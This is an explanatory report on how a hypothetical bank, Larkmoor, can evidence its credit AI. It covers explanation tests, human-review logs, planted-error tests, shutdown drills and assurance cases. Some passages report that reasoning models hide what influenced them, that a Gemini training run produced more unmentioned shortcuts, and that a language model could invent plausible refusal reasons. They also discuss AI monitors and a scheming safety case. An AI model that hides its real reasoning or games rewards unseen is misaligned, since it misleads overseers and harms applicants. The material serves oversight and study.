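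In a removal test, the validators replace the factors named in the notice with the reference group's values and run the model again. In the two-input example with reference A, replacing the missed payment lowers the risk from 20% to 9%, which is below Larkmoor's 10% cutoff. Over the 500 refusals, replacing the named factors might lower the average risk from 17% to 8%, while replacing the same number of inputs at random might lower it only to 15%. The validators need the random comparison because changing several of a refused applicant's details to those of an approved one usually lowers the risk somewhat.

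Replacing an input to test its importance can understate that importance when another input carries the same information. If the model uses both total debt and monthly repayments, replacing one may hardly change the prediction because the other still indicates the debt. Validators can replace related inputs together to avoid this. Cickovic and Serafino similarly suggest reporting importance for groups of inputs, such as credit behaviour or stability, but warn that defining the groups can become a research task when many inputs are correlated.

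A bank also shouldn't present the result of a removal test as a promise. The model would have estimated a lower risk without the missed payment, but that doesn't mean the applicant will be approved next year, because the bank may be using a new version of the model or a different cutoff by then.

### Written reasoning and the inside of a language model

These tests are all hard to apply to the language model that writes Larkmoor's summaries, because the model has billions of parameters and no short list of inputs. But it can write out reasons in plain English, such as "Income is $4,150 a month, taken from the February payslip." This looks to an underwriter like a better explanation than a table of Shapley values.

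However, a model produces its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an appealing explanation may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. At Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the method is still useful because a bank can copy it without access to a model's internals.

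Training can make written reasoning even less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

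This was one training run of one model, and it had nothing to do with lending. It still suggests that Larkmoor should ask its vendor whether training rewarded or punished the content of the model's reasoning. If it did, reasoning that shows no problems is weak evidence that there are none. A problem reported in the reasoning is stronger evidence. If the model writes that it couldn't read a payslip and guessed the figure, staff should check the figure, however reliable such statements generally are.

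The bank can test whether a figure in a summary came from the source the summary cites. Validators change the income on a copy of the February payslip from $4,150 to $3,150 and run the model several times. If the summary still gives $4,150 and still cites that payslip, the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps a bank statement. It is also safer not to let the language model choose the reason codes. If it writes the notice, the software should give it the chosen reasons and compare the finished letter with them, because the model could otherwise write a plausible reason that had no part in the decision.

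Other researchers try to read a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe work that partly traced the steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku turned a prompt into a response. Complete explanations have proved much harder. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

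A bank can't do this work without the model's files. If the developer of a leading model can't fully explain how it works, an examiner should not accept a bank's claim that it can. The samples that Larkmoor's underwriters marked remain the better evidence about the summaries.

### Whether other controls can stand in for an explanation

Supervisors broadly agree that current explanation methods are weak, but agree less on what banks should do about them. The PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms in two sessions in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). In its slides, the PRA described SHAP, LIME and similar methods as "likely to mislead" about the importance of inputs and therefore about the model's behaviour. It also noted that simpler or more established techniques may be more appropriate where AI brings only limited gains in performance.

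The PRA treats explainability as one of the factors that determine a model's complexity, which affects how much checking the model gets. Some firms had contradictory records of their models' complexity. In the PRA's example, a firm's policy rates every AI model as at least medium complexity, but its inventory lists its AI models as low. An examiner can find that kind of error in minutes without understanding the models.

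The OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk was US examiners' most explicit text on explainability until the OCC rescinded it in April 2026. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it, the handbook called for a judgement on whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use, and had examiners check whether risk ratings took explainability into account. None of the sixteen components in the OCC's November framework is devoted to explainability. For refused loans, examiners now rely mainly on Regulation B, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal.

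Supervisors may also get their own tools for examining the models firms use, without depending on the firms' accounts of them. In Project Noor, the BIS's innovation arm set out to build prototypes with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's FCA. An examiner could then reproduce a bank's explanation instead of only reading it. But if the prototypes use the same family of methods, they will have the same difficulty with correlated inputs. For generative AI, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that a group of public and private experts was working on explainability and transparency in one of four workshops.

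Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the main case for letting other controls compensate for limited explainability. They argue that a strict rule would keep banks from using models that manage risk better, which would hurt customers. They would allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to test often whether outputs stay consistent, monitor them, strengthen its data controls and human oversight, install circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions, and be ready to withdraw the model quickly. For models that set a bank's capital, supervisors could limit AI to certain types of exposure or require a higher capital minimum.

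Part of this argument depends on complex models being much better than interpretable ones, and often they aren't. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Canadian experts think complex models don't always predict more accurately. By Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' test, a gradient-boosted model with an accuracy lead as small as the one among the Danish borrowers would not qualify for an exception.

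The more serious objection is that some of the substitutes depend on the explanation they are meant to replace. An underwriter who can't see why the model scored an applicant at 12.1% can accept or ignore the score, but can't tell whether it rests on a mistake. Monitoring finds errors only after borrowers have defaulted, and it never covers applicants the bank refused. Monitoring also can't give those applicants a reason for the refusal, which the law requires however well the model performs.

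The strength of this objection depends on how the model is used. A fraud model that is hard to explain can still do little harm if an investigator checks each alert, because the investigator can phone the customer to find out whether the payment was genuine. A lender has no similar way to find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Other controls are therefore a reasonable substitute for explanation in fraud detection but a poor one in lending decisions.

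## Records that show human oversight works

Larkmoor can't fully explain its models, so it counts on its six underwriters to catch the software's mistakes. The FSB calls human oversight meaningful if the people involved have enough ability, authority and incentive to step in, and nominal otherwise. In a recruitment example from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, a hiring manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The two reviews look the same in a log that holds only names and times.

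### Forms of oversight and the records they leave

The FSB lists six common forms of human oversight. At Larkmoor they might look like this:

| Form | Example at Larkmoor | Record that it operated |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action ("human in the loop") | An underwriter decides every application | An entry for each decision, timed before the notice went out |
| Monitoring with power to intervene ("human on the loop") | Staff step in when the document agent reports low confidence | Alerts, response times and actions taken, including alerts nobody answered |
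| Limits set in advance ("human in command") | Managers let the agent email applicants but not change loan files | Dated approval of the limits, the agent's actual permissions, blocked attempts |
| AI support for human monitors ("AI in the loop") | A second model picks files for people to check | Tests of the second model, its flags, and human checks of files it passed |
| Shutdown ("kill switch") | A duty manager can stop the agent | Timed drills and real stops |
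| Customer appeal ("contestability") | A refused applicant asks for a fresh decision | Appeals received, who decided them, how many succeeded and why |

A firm can easily claim one form of oversight and practise another. For example, if a bank's AI agent emails an applicant at 15:02 and an employee reads the email at 17:30, the bank is monitoring the agent, not approving its actions. An examiner can detect this by comparing the time of each approval with the time of the action.

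Monitoring is the hardest form of oversight to prove, because a quarter without interventions may mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody was watching. Larkmoor can tell which by sending its monitoring staff a few false alerts and timing their responses.

### What to log when a person reviews a decision

Suppose an underwriter overruled the credit model in May 2025. A useful entry would hold:

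| Field | Logged value | Use to an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Score of 11.2%, summary text, both payslips; bank statement not opened | Judging whether the reviewer could have spotted an error |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Identifying overrides |
| Time spent | 6 minutes 40 seconds with the file active | Finding reviews too short to be real |
| Decision | Approve | Comparing with the recommendation |
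| Reason | Missed payment was the other lender's mistake; its letter attached | Checking the reason against a document |
| Later outcome | Not in default after 12 months | Judging whether overrides help |
| Training | Course passed in February 2025; spotted 7 of 10 wrong cases | Checking competence |
| Authority | May overrule refusals on loans up to $25,000 | Checking that the reviewer had the power to decide |

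The time spent on a review is better evidence that it was poor than that it was good. An underwriter cannot read two payslips and a bank statement in 15 seconds, but one who had the file open for ten minutes may not have been reading it.

The reason field is useful only if its entries are specific. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects firms to log what reviewers did to challenge or override an automated decision and what they considered. An entry such as "underwriter judgement", chosen from a menu, would not show an examiner why the reviewer made the decision. The ICO also expects firms to be able to review a rogue reviewer's decisions again, so staff need to be able to search the log by reviewer.

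Formal authority to override a model can mean little if using it counts against the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding should not hurt a reviewer's career when performance is measured by throughput. If an underwriter needs two minutes to agree with the model but twelve to overrule it, because overruling requires a written reason, a bonus for files closed in effect rewards agreement. An examiner should therefore ask for the bonus scheme along with the log. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions rather than the number of files closed.

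### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. A bank can easily calculate it from the log and may offer it as proof that its reviewers think for themselves.

Suppose 98% of the recommendations on Larkmoor's 200,000 applications are right, meaning that a careful underwriter with the whole file would agree with them. The other 4,000 are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 4,000, a rate of 2%. A reviewer who reads nothing and overrides a random 2% of files has the same rate:

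| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Random 2% | 4,000 | 80 | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

The random reviewer makes almost twice as many wrong decisions as someone who simply agrees with the software every time.

Overrides are more informative when broken down by person, team and time of day. The FSB suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, and overrides that suggest the system is seriously misaligned. At Larkmoor, an underwriter with no overrides in 5,000 files deserves a closer look, because about 100 of those recommendations were probably wrong. A team whose overrides stop after 4 p.m. also deserves a closer look.

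Loan outcomes can also show whether underwriters were right to override the model, but only when they approved someone it would have refused. Suppose that over six months they approved 500 such applicants with an average predicted risk of 13%, so the model predicts 65 defaults. If only 40 default, the gap is more than three standard deviations, and the underwriters evidently knew something that was missing from the model. When they refuse someone the model would have approved, the bank never learns whether that applicant would have defaulted.

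### Planting errors to see who notices

Larkmoor can test its reviewers more directly by giving them recommendations it knows to be wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests with real people, which take far more resources. A planted-error test is a test with real people that takes relatively few resources. The ICO lists a similar exercise, which it calls mystery shopping, as an option.

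The validators prepare 40 files from old applications. In 20, the model receives an income twelve times too high and recommends approval. In the other 20, the credit report belongs to a different person with the same name, and the model recommends refusal. The documents in each file contain enough to reveal the mistake. The validators mix these files with 360 ordinary ones whose recommendations they have confirmed are right, then feed all 400 into the normal queue over a month. The underwriters know such tests happen but not when. The software holds back any decision on a planted file so no letter goes out. Before the test starts, the validators deposit a hash of the list of planted files with an outside timestamping service.

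The underwriters catch 14 of the 40 errors, or 35%. With so few files, the true rate could be some way from that. A standard formula for the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.35, n is 40 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 22% to 50%. Planting 160 errors and catching the same share would narrow it to between 28% and 43%.

Larkmoor's claim that a person reviews every decision could be true even if about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations went through. If 4,000 recommendations a year are wrong, the underwriters would catch about 1,400 and miss about 2,600.

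The breakdown by type of error shows which check to improve first. Suppose the underwriters caught 11 of the 20 wrong incomes but only 3 of the 20 wrong credit reports. They evidently compare the income with the payslips more often than they compare the name and address on the credit report with the application. The bank could have software compare the names and addresses, and have people review only the cases where they differ.

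A test also has to count the good recommendations that reviewers spoil. If c is the share of wrong recommendations they catch, f the share of right ones they wrongly change, and w the share of recommendations that are wrong, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

c × w > f × (1 − w)

With c at 35% and w at 2%, review reduces the total number of mistakes only if f stays below about 0.7%. If the underwriters wrongly changed 9 of the 360 ordinary files, f would be 2.5%, and even the bottom of the 95% interval, 1.3%, would be too high. At 2.5%, they would correct 1,400 wrong decisions a year and make 4,900 correct ones wrong, so the bank would make fewer mistakes without review. This calculation treats all mistakes alike, but correcting a wrong refusal may be worth more than avoiding a slightly risky loan. Larkmoor could also have a second underwriter confirm each override before it takes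 effect. With about 6,300 overrides a year at ten minutes each, that would take about 1,050 hours a year.

People who suspect a test will try harder, so the 35% is more likely to flatter the underwriters than to do them an injustice.

### Automation bias and its opposite

People sometimes accept automated advice even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Both errors are called automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 aviation experiment in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

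Accurate systems may make this worse, because a reviewer who has agreed with 200 good recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which recruiters who trust a high-performing AI too much "fall asleep at the wheel" and so screen résumés less well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

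But automation bias doesn't appear everywhere. *Man and machine* (2026) reviewed studies of judges who receive algorithmic risk scores and found no sign of over-reliance. The first field trial, with 1,891 cases, detected no effect of the scores. This result is reassuring about bias, but it also means the tool made little difference.

Bankers can be influenced by AI and also resist it in the same experiment. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a 2023 experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose whom to lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, for small real payments. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a generic AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers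 warned the last group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't help much. People followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. But even when either AI clearly preferred one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always agreeing. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They also found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so a bank that checks its model for discrimination should check the overrides too.

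### When review helped lenders and when it didn't

At a large German savings bank, Yang and colleagues had 27 bankers each judge ten personal loans as investments, first alone and then with an AI's risk rating. The bankers moved towards the AI but still disagreed with it on 30% of the 270 final recommendations. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points below the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. The bank then showed customers advice on ten of the loans. The bankers' advice differed from the AI's on two of these, correcting one mistake and introducing another, so each version was right on seven.

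Customers nevertheless followed the advice more when they knew a banker had worked on it. A follow-up experiment suggested that they trusted it more emotionally, not that they thought it more accurate. This helped them because the advice was good. But a bank that advertises human review may gain customers' trust even if the review improves nothing, so examiners have reason to check such claims. Yang and colleagues' method is also worth copying. If Larkmoor hid the recommendation on a sample of files until the underwriter had recorded a provisional decision, its log would show how often the software changed underwriters' decisions and whether the changes were improvements.

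*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the review studies, covers 18,490 loans from a Chinese small-business lender. The 24 loan officers in the study had the final say after receiving an AI recommendation and meeting the borrower for about 30 minutes. Average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms, though the officers made about 43% of the loans less valuable. They did better when they used information the AI lacked, such as the borrower's business prospects or family support. They did worse at peak hours, around national holidays, when they shared a home town with the borrower, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

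The evidence for the gain in profit is weaker than the evidence for the variation. Chen and colleagues could not observe how borrowers would have behaved on the AI's terms, so they assumed that defaults would have been just as frequent. But the officers lent 27% more on average, at lower rates and for longer, which could itself change the risk. The circumstances that made officers better or worse are more useful to an examiner, since most of them appear in an ordinary log. Larkmoor could compare its underwriters' results by hour and workload without running an experiment.

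In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number, with mixed effects. Officers made better use of what borrowers told them, and favouritism and sales pressure did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more.

Other studies found clearer benefits. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), people and an algorithm together evaluated loan applications better than either did alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gain came from a small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. Frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed, but made their disagreements more accurate. They rejected fewer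 good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

The American online lender LendingClub picks some borrowers at random for human checks. *Second Opinions* found that the reviewers raised interest rates, and that these increases predicted default even after accounting for the AI's predictions. So the reviewers had found risk that the AI missed, though the study suggests that some of their caution may have come from concern for their own position.

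CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* describes a randomised experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams with 2 million loan applications in 40 American states. According to Chen and colleagues, machine underwriters did better than human ones, partly because people underpriced loans to win business. This shows that software can outperform an underwriter, but not whether an underwriter could improve the software's decisions.

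Review seems to help most when reviewers have information the model lacks, can see its reasons and have time to use both. Larkmoor's underwriters have little more than three minutes per file and don't meet the applicant, so the bank can't rely on the good results from these studies and has to produce evidence from its own reviews.

### The dispute over human review

Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* on 21 May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. Jakubowski (2026) had reported in February, in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down*, that industry participants were telling the Bank the model was breaking down at firms that use AI at scale.

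AI agents provide the strongest grounds for looking beyond human review of each action. Computer Weekly reported a speech in which Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated governance might be necessary. Bank of England minutes from June record similar views from an industry consortium. Its members proposed wargaming as an alternative, which means simulating how a system might fail, including how it responds to unfamiliar data. For highly autonomous systems, the Financial Stability Board points to human-in-command, in which people set the limits and manage the overall effect.

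Human oversight can also be unfair to the reviewer. The EDPS (2025), the EU institutions' data protection authority, warns against using it to blame the reviewer when a system fails. For example, a bank could easily blame an underwriter who has three minutes per file for a wrong income figure that the bank's own software supplied.

Data protection regulators make the best case for human review of individual decisions. A person who is refused a loan may want someone to look at the case and change the result, and accountability for the whole process doesn't provide that. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement in a decision is meaningful only if the reviewer looks at the decision before it takes effect, can change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes the relevant data into account. This must happen for every decision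 about a person, so spot checks are not enough.

However, the guidance doesn't forbid automated decisions. A British lender that can't properly review every refusal may be able to treat its decisions as automated and provide safeguards instead. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers these safeguards, which include human intervention on request and the chance to contest the decision. This would be more honest than having staff click to approve refusals they haven't properly reviewed. It would also produce better records, because an appeal leaves a record of the complaint, the second review and the answer.

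If Larkmoor received 1,200 appeals in a year and reversed no decisions, the appeal is probably a formality. If it reversed 180, staff should find out whether many of those decisions shared the same error, and whether it also affected applicants who didn't appeal. A very low number of appeals may only mean that the telephone number is hard to find in the letter.

HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The results from China support a weaker version of this claim, since loan officers helped when they learned information the model didn't have.

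Supporters and critics of human review are mostly thinking of different decisions. A person can't usefully approve each of the hundreds of steps an AI agent takes, and a bank that claims its staff do so is probably wrong. Refusing a loan, by contrast, is a single decision that greatly affects one person, and someone can still reconsider it. Human review of refused loans is worth keeping if the bank has tested whether it catches mistakes.

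### Reviewers' workload, and AI that watches AI

The law firm DLA Piper warns that high volumes can quietly turn a tool that supports decisions into one that makes them. Larkmoor can calculate when this happens. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing 200,000 applications a year takes about 33,300 hours. An underwriter works 1,750 hours a year, so the bank needs 19 underwriters but has six. For every 10% rise in applications, it would need almost two more.

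Larkmoor could instead review fewer files and spend enough time on each. If 60,000 applications a year have a recommendation to refuse or a score close to the cutoff, six underwriters could spend ten minutes on each one. But the bank would then have to stop claiming that a person reviews every decision, and it would still need to check a random sample of the other applications.

A second AI system could also choose which files the underwriters review. The FSB expects this to become more common as firms use more AI, and The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI. Suppose a second model flags 20,000 of Larkmoor's files, which contain 70% of the 4,000 wrong recommendations. With half an hour per file, the underwriters catch 60% of the errors in those files. Together, the underwriters and the model catch 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of all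 the wrong recommendations. That is only a little better than the 35% in the planted-error test, and reporting only the 60% would be badly misleading.

The other 1,200 errors never reach a person. They are spread over 180,000 unflagged files, so a random check of 300 would find about two. Planting errors in files before they reach the second model gives a much better measure of what that model misses.

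An AI monitor, like an AI marker, can share the failings of the system it checks. Andrew Devin argues in his *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* that firms should be able to test and reconstruct the monitor's work too. The inventory should also list the monitor's data sources, so staff can see whether both systems depend on the same feed.

### Shutdown drills

A policy that someone can stop the agent doesn't show that anyone could do it on a Sunday. The FSB's idea of a kill switch ranges from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people, and a bank can practise either. The record of a drill at Larkmoor might read:

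| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Test alert: agent appears to be emailing the wrong applicants |
| 10:09 | Duty manager opens the alert |
| 10:12 | Manager orders a stop |
| 10:13 | Software blocks new actions by the agent |
| 10:19 | Mail server sends the last of 14 test emails already in its queue |
| 10:40 | Staff confirm that they have taken over document requests |

The switch took one minute, but in a real incident customers would have kept receiving emails for 19 minutes. Only the mail server's log shows the last email, so a drill that relied on the agent's own log would have recorded a stop at 10:13. A useful follow-up would be to change the switch so that it also empties the queue, then run a second drill to confirm that the change works.

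A bank also has to be able to manage without the system. If Larkmoor switched off the language model, six underwriters taking 12 minutes to read each applicant's documents could handle 210 of the roughly 800 applications that arrive each day. Managers who know that a shutdown creates a backlog of about 590 files a day will hesitate to order one, so the drill should include a day of work without the summaries, or at least a plan for extra staff.

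Examiners should ask who may stop the system, who takes over when that person is away, and who approves a restart. Records of real stops are better evidence than records of drills, especially if a manager stopped the system over a false alarm and nobody punished the mistake.

### Board minutes as evidence of challenge

Relying more on overall accountability requires separate records of it. The FSB suggests keeping a responsibility matrix that names who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, and having staff who did not help build the system monitor it once it is live. The matrix shows who should act, but the board's papers need to show whether directors questioned what those people told them.

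A minute such as "The board noted the AI report and was satisfied with the controls" only asserts that oversight worked. Suppose Larkmoor's minutes for June 2026 instead record that a director asked why underwriters had caught only 14 of the 40 planted errors, that management proposed more training, and that the board refused to let the agent order credit reports until a second test. An examiner can check that decision against other records. The agent's permissions should be unchanged over the summer, and the validators should have a second test result. If the underwriters caught 26 of 40 new errors in October, their detection rate rose from 35% to 65%, with an interval of about 50% to 78% for the new rate.

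Board minutes are usually short, and a secretary writes them after the meeting, often with a lawyer's help. The papers directors receive beforehand and the action list that follows are less polished and more informative. Directors can hardly challenge a catch rate that was missing from their papers, and they may see very little if those papers consist of a vendor's summary. APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, has been concerned about boards relying on such summaries. An examiner who finds no questions about AI in a year of minutes should check the papers before blaming the directors.

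## Assembling the evidence file, including what vendors hold

By December 2026, Larkmoor holds test reports, logs, explanation tests, planted-error results and board papers on its credit model. If the bank sends an examiner 60 loose documents, the examiner has to work out which ones still apply and what each is meant to prove. In a good evidence file, the bank has already recorded both.

A bank can organise the file around a checklist of controls, a standard document describing the model, or an argument for a specific claim. The choice affects which gaps an examiner will notice.

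### A checklist of 230 objectives

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is a checklist of 230 control objectives, each a policy, process or step meant to reduce a risk from AI. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced it in February 2026 in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes it. The framework creates no legal duties, but the law firm ZwillGen predicts in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) that it will become a reference in examinations and contract negotiations.

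A firm first fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. It starts with the most advanced stage and stops at the first one where any of six statements applies. According to FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026), 21 objectives apply at the Initial stage, 126 at Minimal, 193 at Evolving and all 230 at Embedded. Larkmoor has only two AI systems, but it would probably stop at Embedded and have to address all 230 objectives, because it uses a model it built itself, and sensitive data, to recommend lending decisions.

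The objectives sit under four functions borrowed from NIST: 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) sets out one of them with the levels above it, which in shortened form are:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Function: Govern | The organisation has a culture of risk management |
| Category GV-1 | It has effective, transparent policies and practices for AI risk |
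| Sub-category GV-1.1 | It understands, manages and documents the legal requirements on AI |
| Objective GV-1.1.1 | It tracks the laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements that apply, builds them into its AI policies and operations, and verifies compliance as they change |

A companion guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for every objective, or 920 examples in all. KPMG, which contributed to the framework, says the examples are illustrative and may not satisfy a regulator or auditor. Larkmoor could choose its own evidence for GV-1.1.1, starting with a dated register of the rules that apply to its AI and the register's entry for 17 April 2026, when SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7. It could add the amended model policy and an auditor's check in June that no procedure still cited the old guidance.

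The same example shows that checklists can go out of date. The framework lists SR 11-7 as a reference, but the agencies withdrew it eight weeks after the framework came out. A bank that ticked GV-1.1.1 in March and never returned to it would have had an outdated policy by May.

Checklists are good for finding gaps that nobody had noticed. FTI Consulting gives the example of a hypothetical bank with a customer chatbot and a ChatGPT subscription for all staff. The bank bought the chatbot through its normal procurement process, so it probably has most of the records for it. By working through the checklist, the bank then comes to the ChatGPT subscription, for which it may have no policy on acceptable use, data retention or supervision. But the bank can't fill in the questionnaire until it knows where it uses AI, and building that inventory is one of the framework's tasks.

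A tick also shows only that a control exists and omits its results. Larkmoor met objective MS-2.4.1, which covers performance monitoring in production, in May 2026 with the test that showed 300 defaults against a predicted 240. An examiner who read only the ticks would not have known that the model had failed.

In a law firm's client alert, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, Mushahwar and Rippe (2026) predict that examiners will ask where the bank has implemented each control, who owns it, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. No regulator is the source of this prediction, but a checklist with a column for each answer is still far more useful than one with only ticks. NIST also suggests that firms record which risks they have decided not to measure and why. An examiner can then challenge the firm's reasoning, which is hard to do if the cell is blank.

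### Model cards

A model card is a short document with standard headings covering what the model is for, what data went into it, how well it did in tests and where it fails. A system card covers the model together with the software around it. Exhibit C, the insurance commissioners' form for high-risk models, is much the same.

A card is easy to write, and an examiner can read it in five minutes and compare it with the cards for a bank's other models. It makes a good first page for an evidence file, but it isn't enough on its own because it doesn't relate the information under one heading to the information under another. For example, Larkmoor's card might give an AUC of 0.70 under "Performance" and "less accurate on larger loans" under "Limitations". The examiner still wouldn't know how much less accurate the model was on larger loans, or whether the bank went on using its scores for them.

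*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of this problem. Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They also read the model card and the company's safety framework, but still couldn't tell whether the argument had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

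### Assurance cases

Those reviewers examined an assurance case, which engineers also call a safety case when it concerns safety. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes a definition of an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". Regulators and standards bodies require or recommend such cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling and defence equipment, and the US Food and Drug Administration requests them for infusion pumps.

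The writer starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until a record can support each one. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a common notation in which assumptions that need their own justification become side-claims, so a reader can see them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds a systematic search for doubts, known as defeaters, which stay in the document with their answers. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, since a person building a case for a system tends to collect evidence in its favour.

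*DEMM-Bench* (2026) notes that British guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute already presents explanations of AI as claims, arguments and evidence.

### One claim traced to its records

Suppose Larkmoor wants to claim that version 3.2 of the credit model, which entered service on 17 July 2026, is accurate enough for personal loans. The developers corrected its probabilities using loans from January to March 2025, so a good result on those loans would prove little. The validators test it on 9,600 loans from April to June 2025 instead. Someone then raises a doubt about larger loans, and they split the results at $15,000, a boundary the bank's lending policy already used:

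| Loan size | Loans | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $15,000 | 8,400 | 252 | 259 | 0.4 |
| $15,000 and over | 1,200 | 36 | 54 | 3.0 |
| All | 9,600 | 288 | 313 | 1.5 |

Taken together, the loans pass Larkmoor's limit of two standard deviations. The larger loans fail it badly, with half as many defaults again as the model predicted. The bank therefore narrows its claim to loans under $15,000 and switches off the model's recommendations for the rest. The finished branch looks like this:

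| Part of the case | Larkmoor's entry | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3.2 predicts default accurately enough to recommend decisions on personal loans under $15,000, at a 10% cutoff | Accuracy case, 2 November 2026 |
| Meaning of "accurately enough" | AUC of at least 0.68; defaults within 2 standard deviations of the prediction | Test plan, 9 December 2024 |
| Argument | A model that met both limits on loans not used to build or correct it should do so on similar loans in the next few months | Accuracy case |
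| Sub-claim: the tested model is the one in service | The same file hash appears in the test report, the version record and the log | Version record, 17 July; log check, 2 November |
| Sub-claim: no loans are missing from the test | The test list matches the main ledger | Ledger comparison, 3 July |
| Sub-claim: the model predicts the right number of defaults | 252 predicted, 259 observed | Test report, 10 July |
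| Sub-claim: the model ranks borrowers well enough | AUC 0.70 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.73) | Test report, 10 July |
| Assumption: current applicants resemble those of 2025 | Population stability index of 0.04 | Monitoring report, 20 October |
| Contrary evidence | Version 3.1 failed in May. Loans from July to September 2025 had 262 defaults against 243 predicted, within the limit but again too many | Test report, 22 May; monitoring report, 20 October |
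| Remaining doubt | Nobody knows how refused applicants would have repaid. The true AUC could be slightly below 0.68. There are too few borrowers under 25 to judge | Accuracy case |

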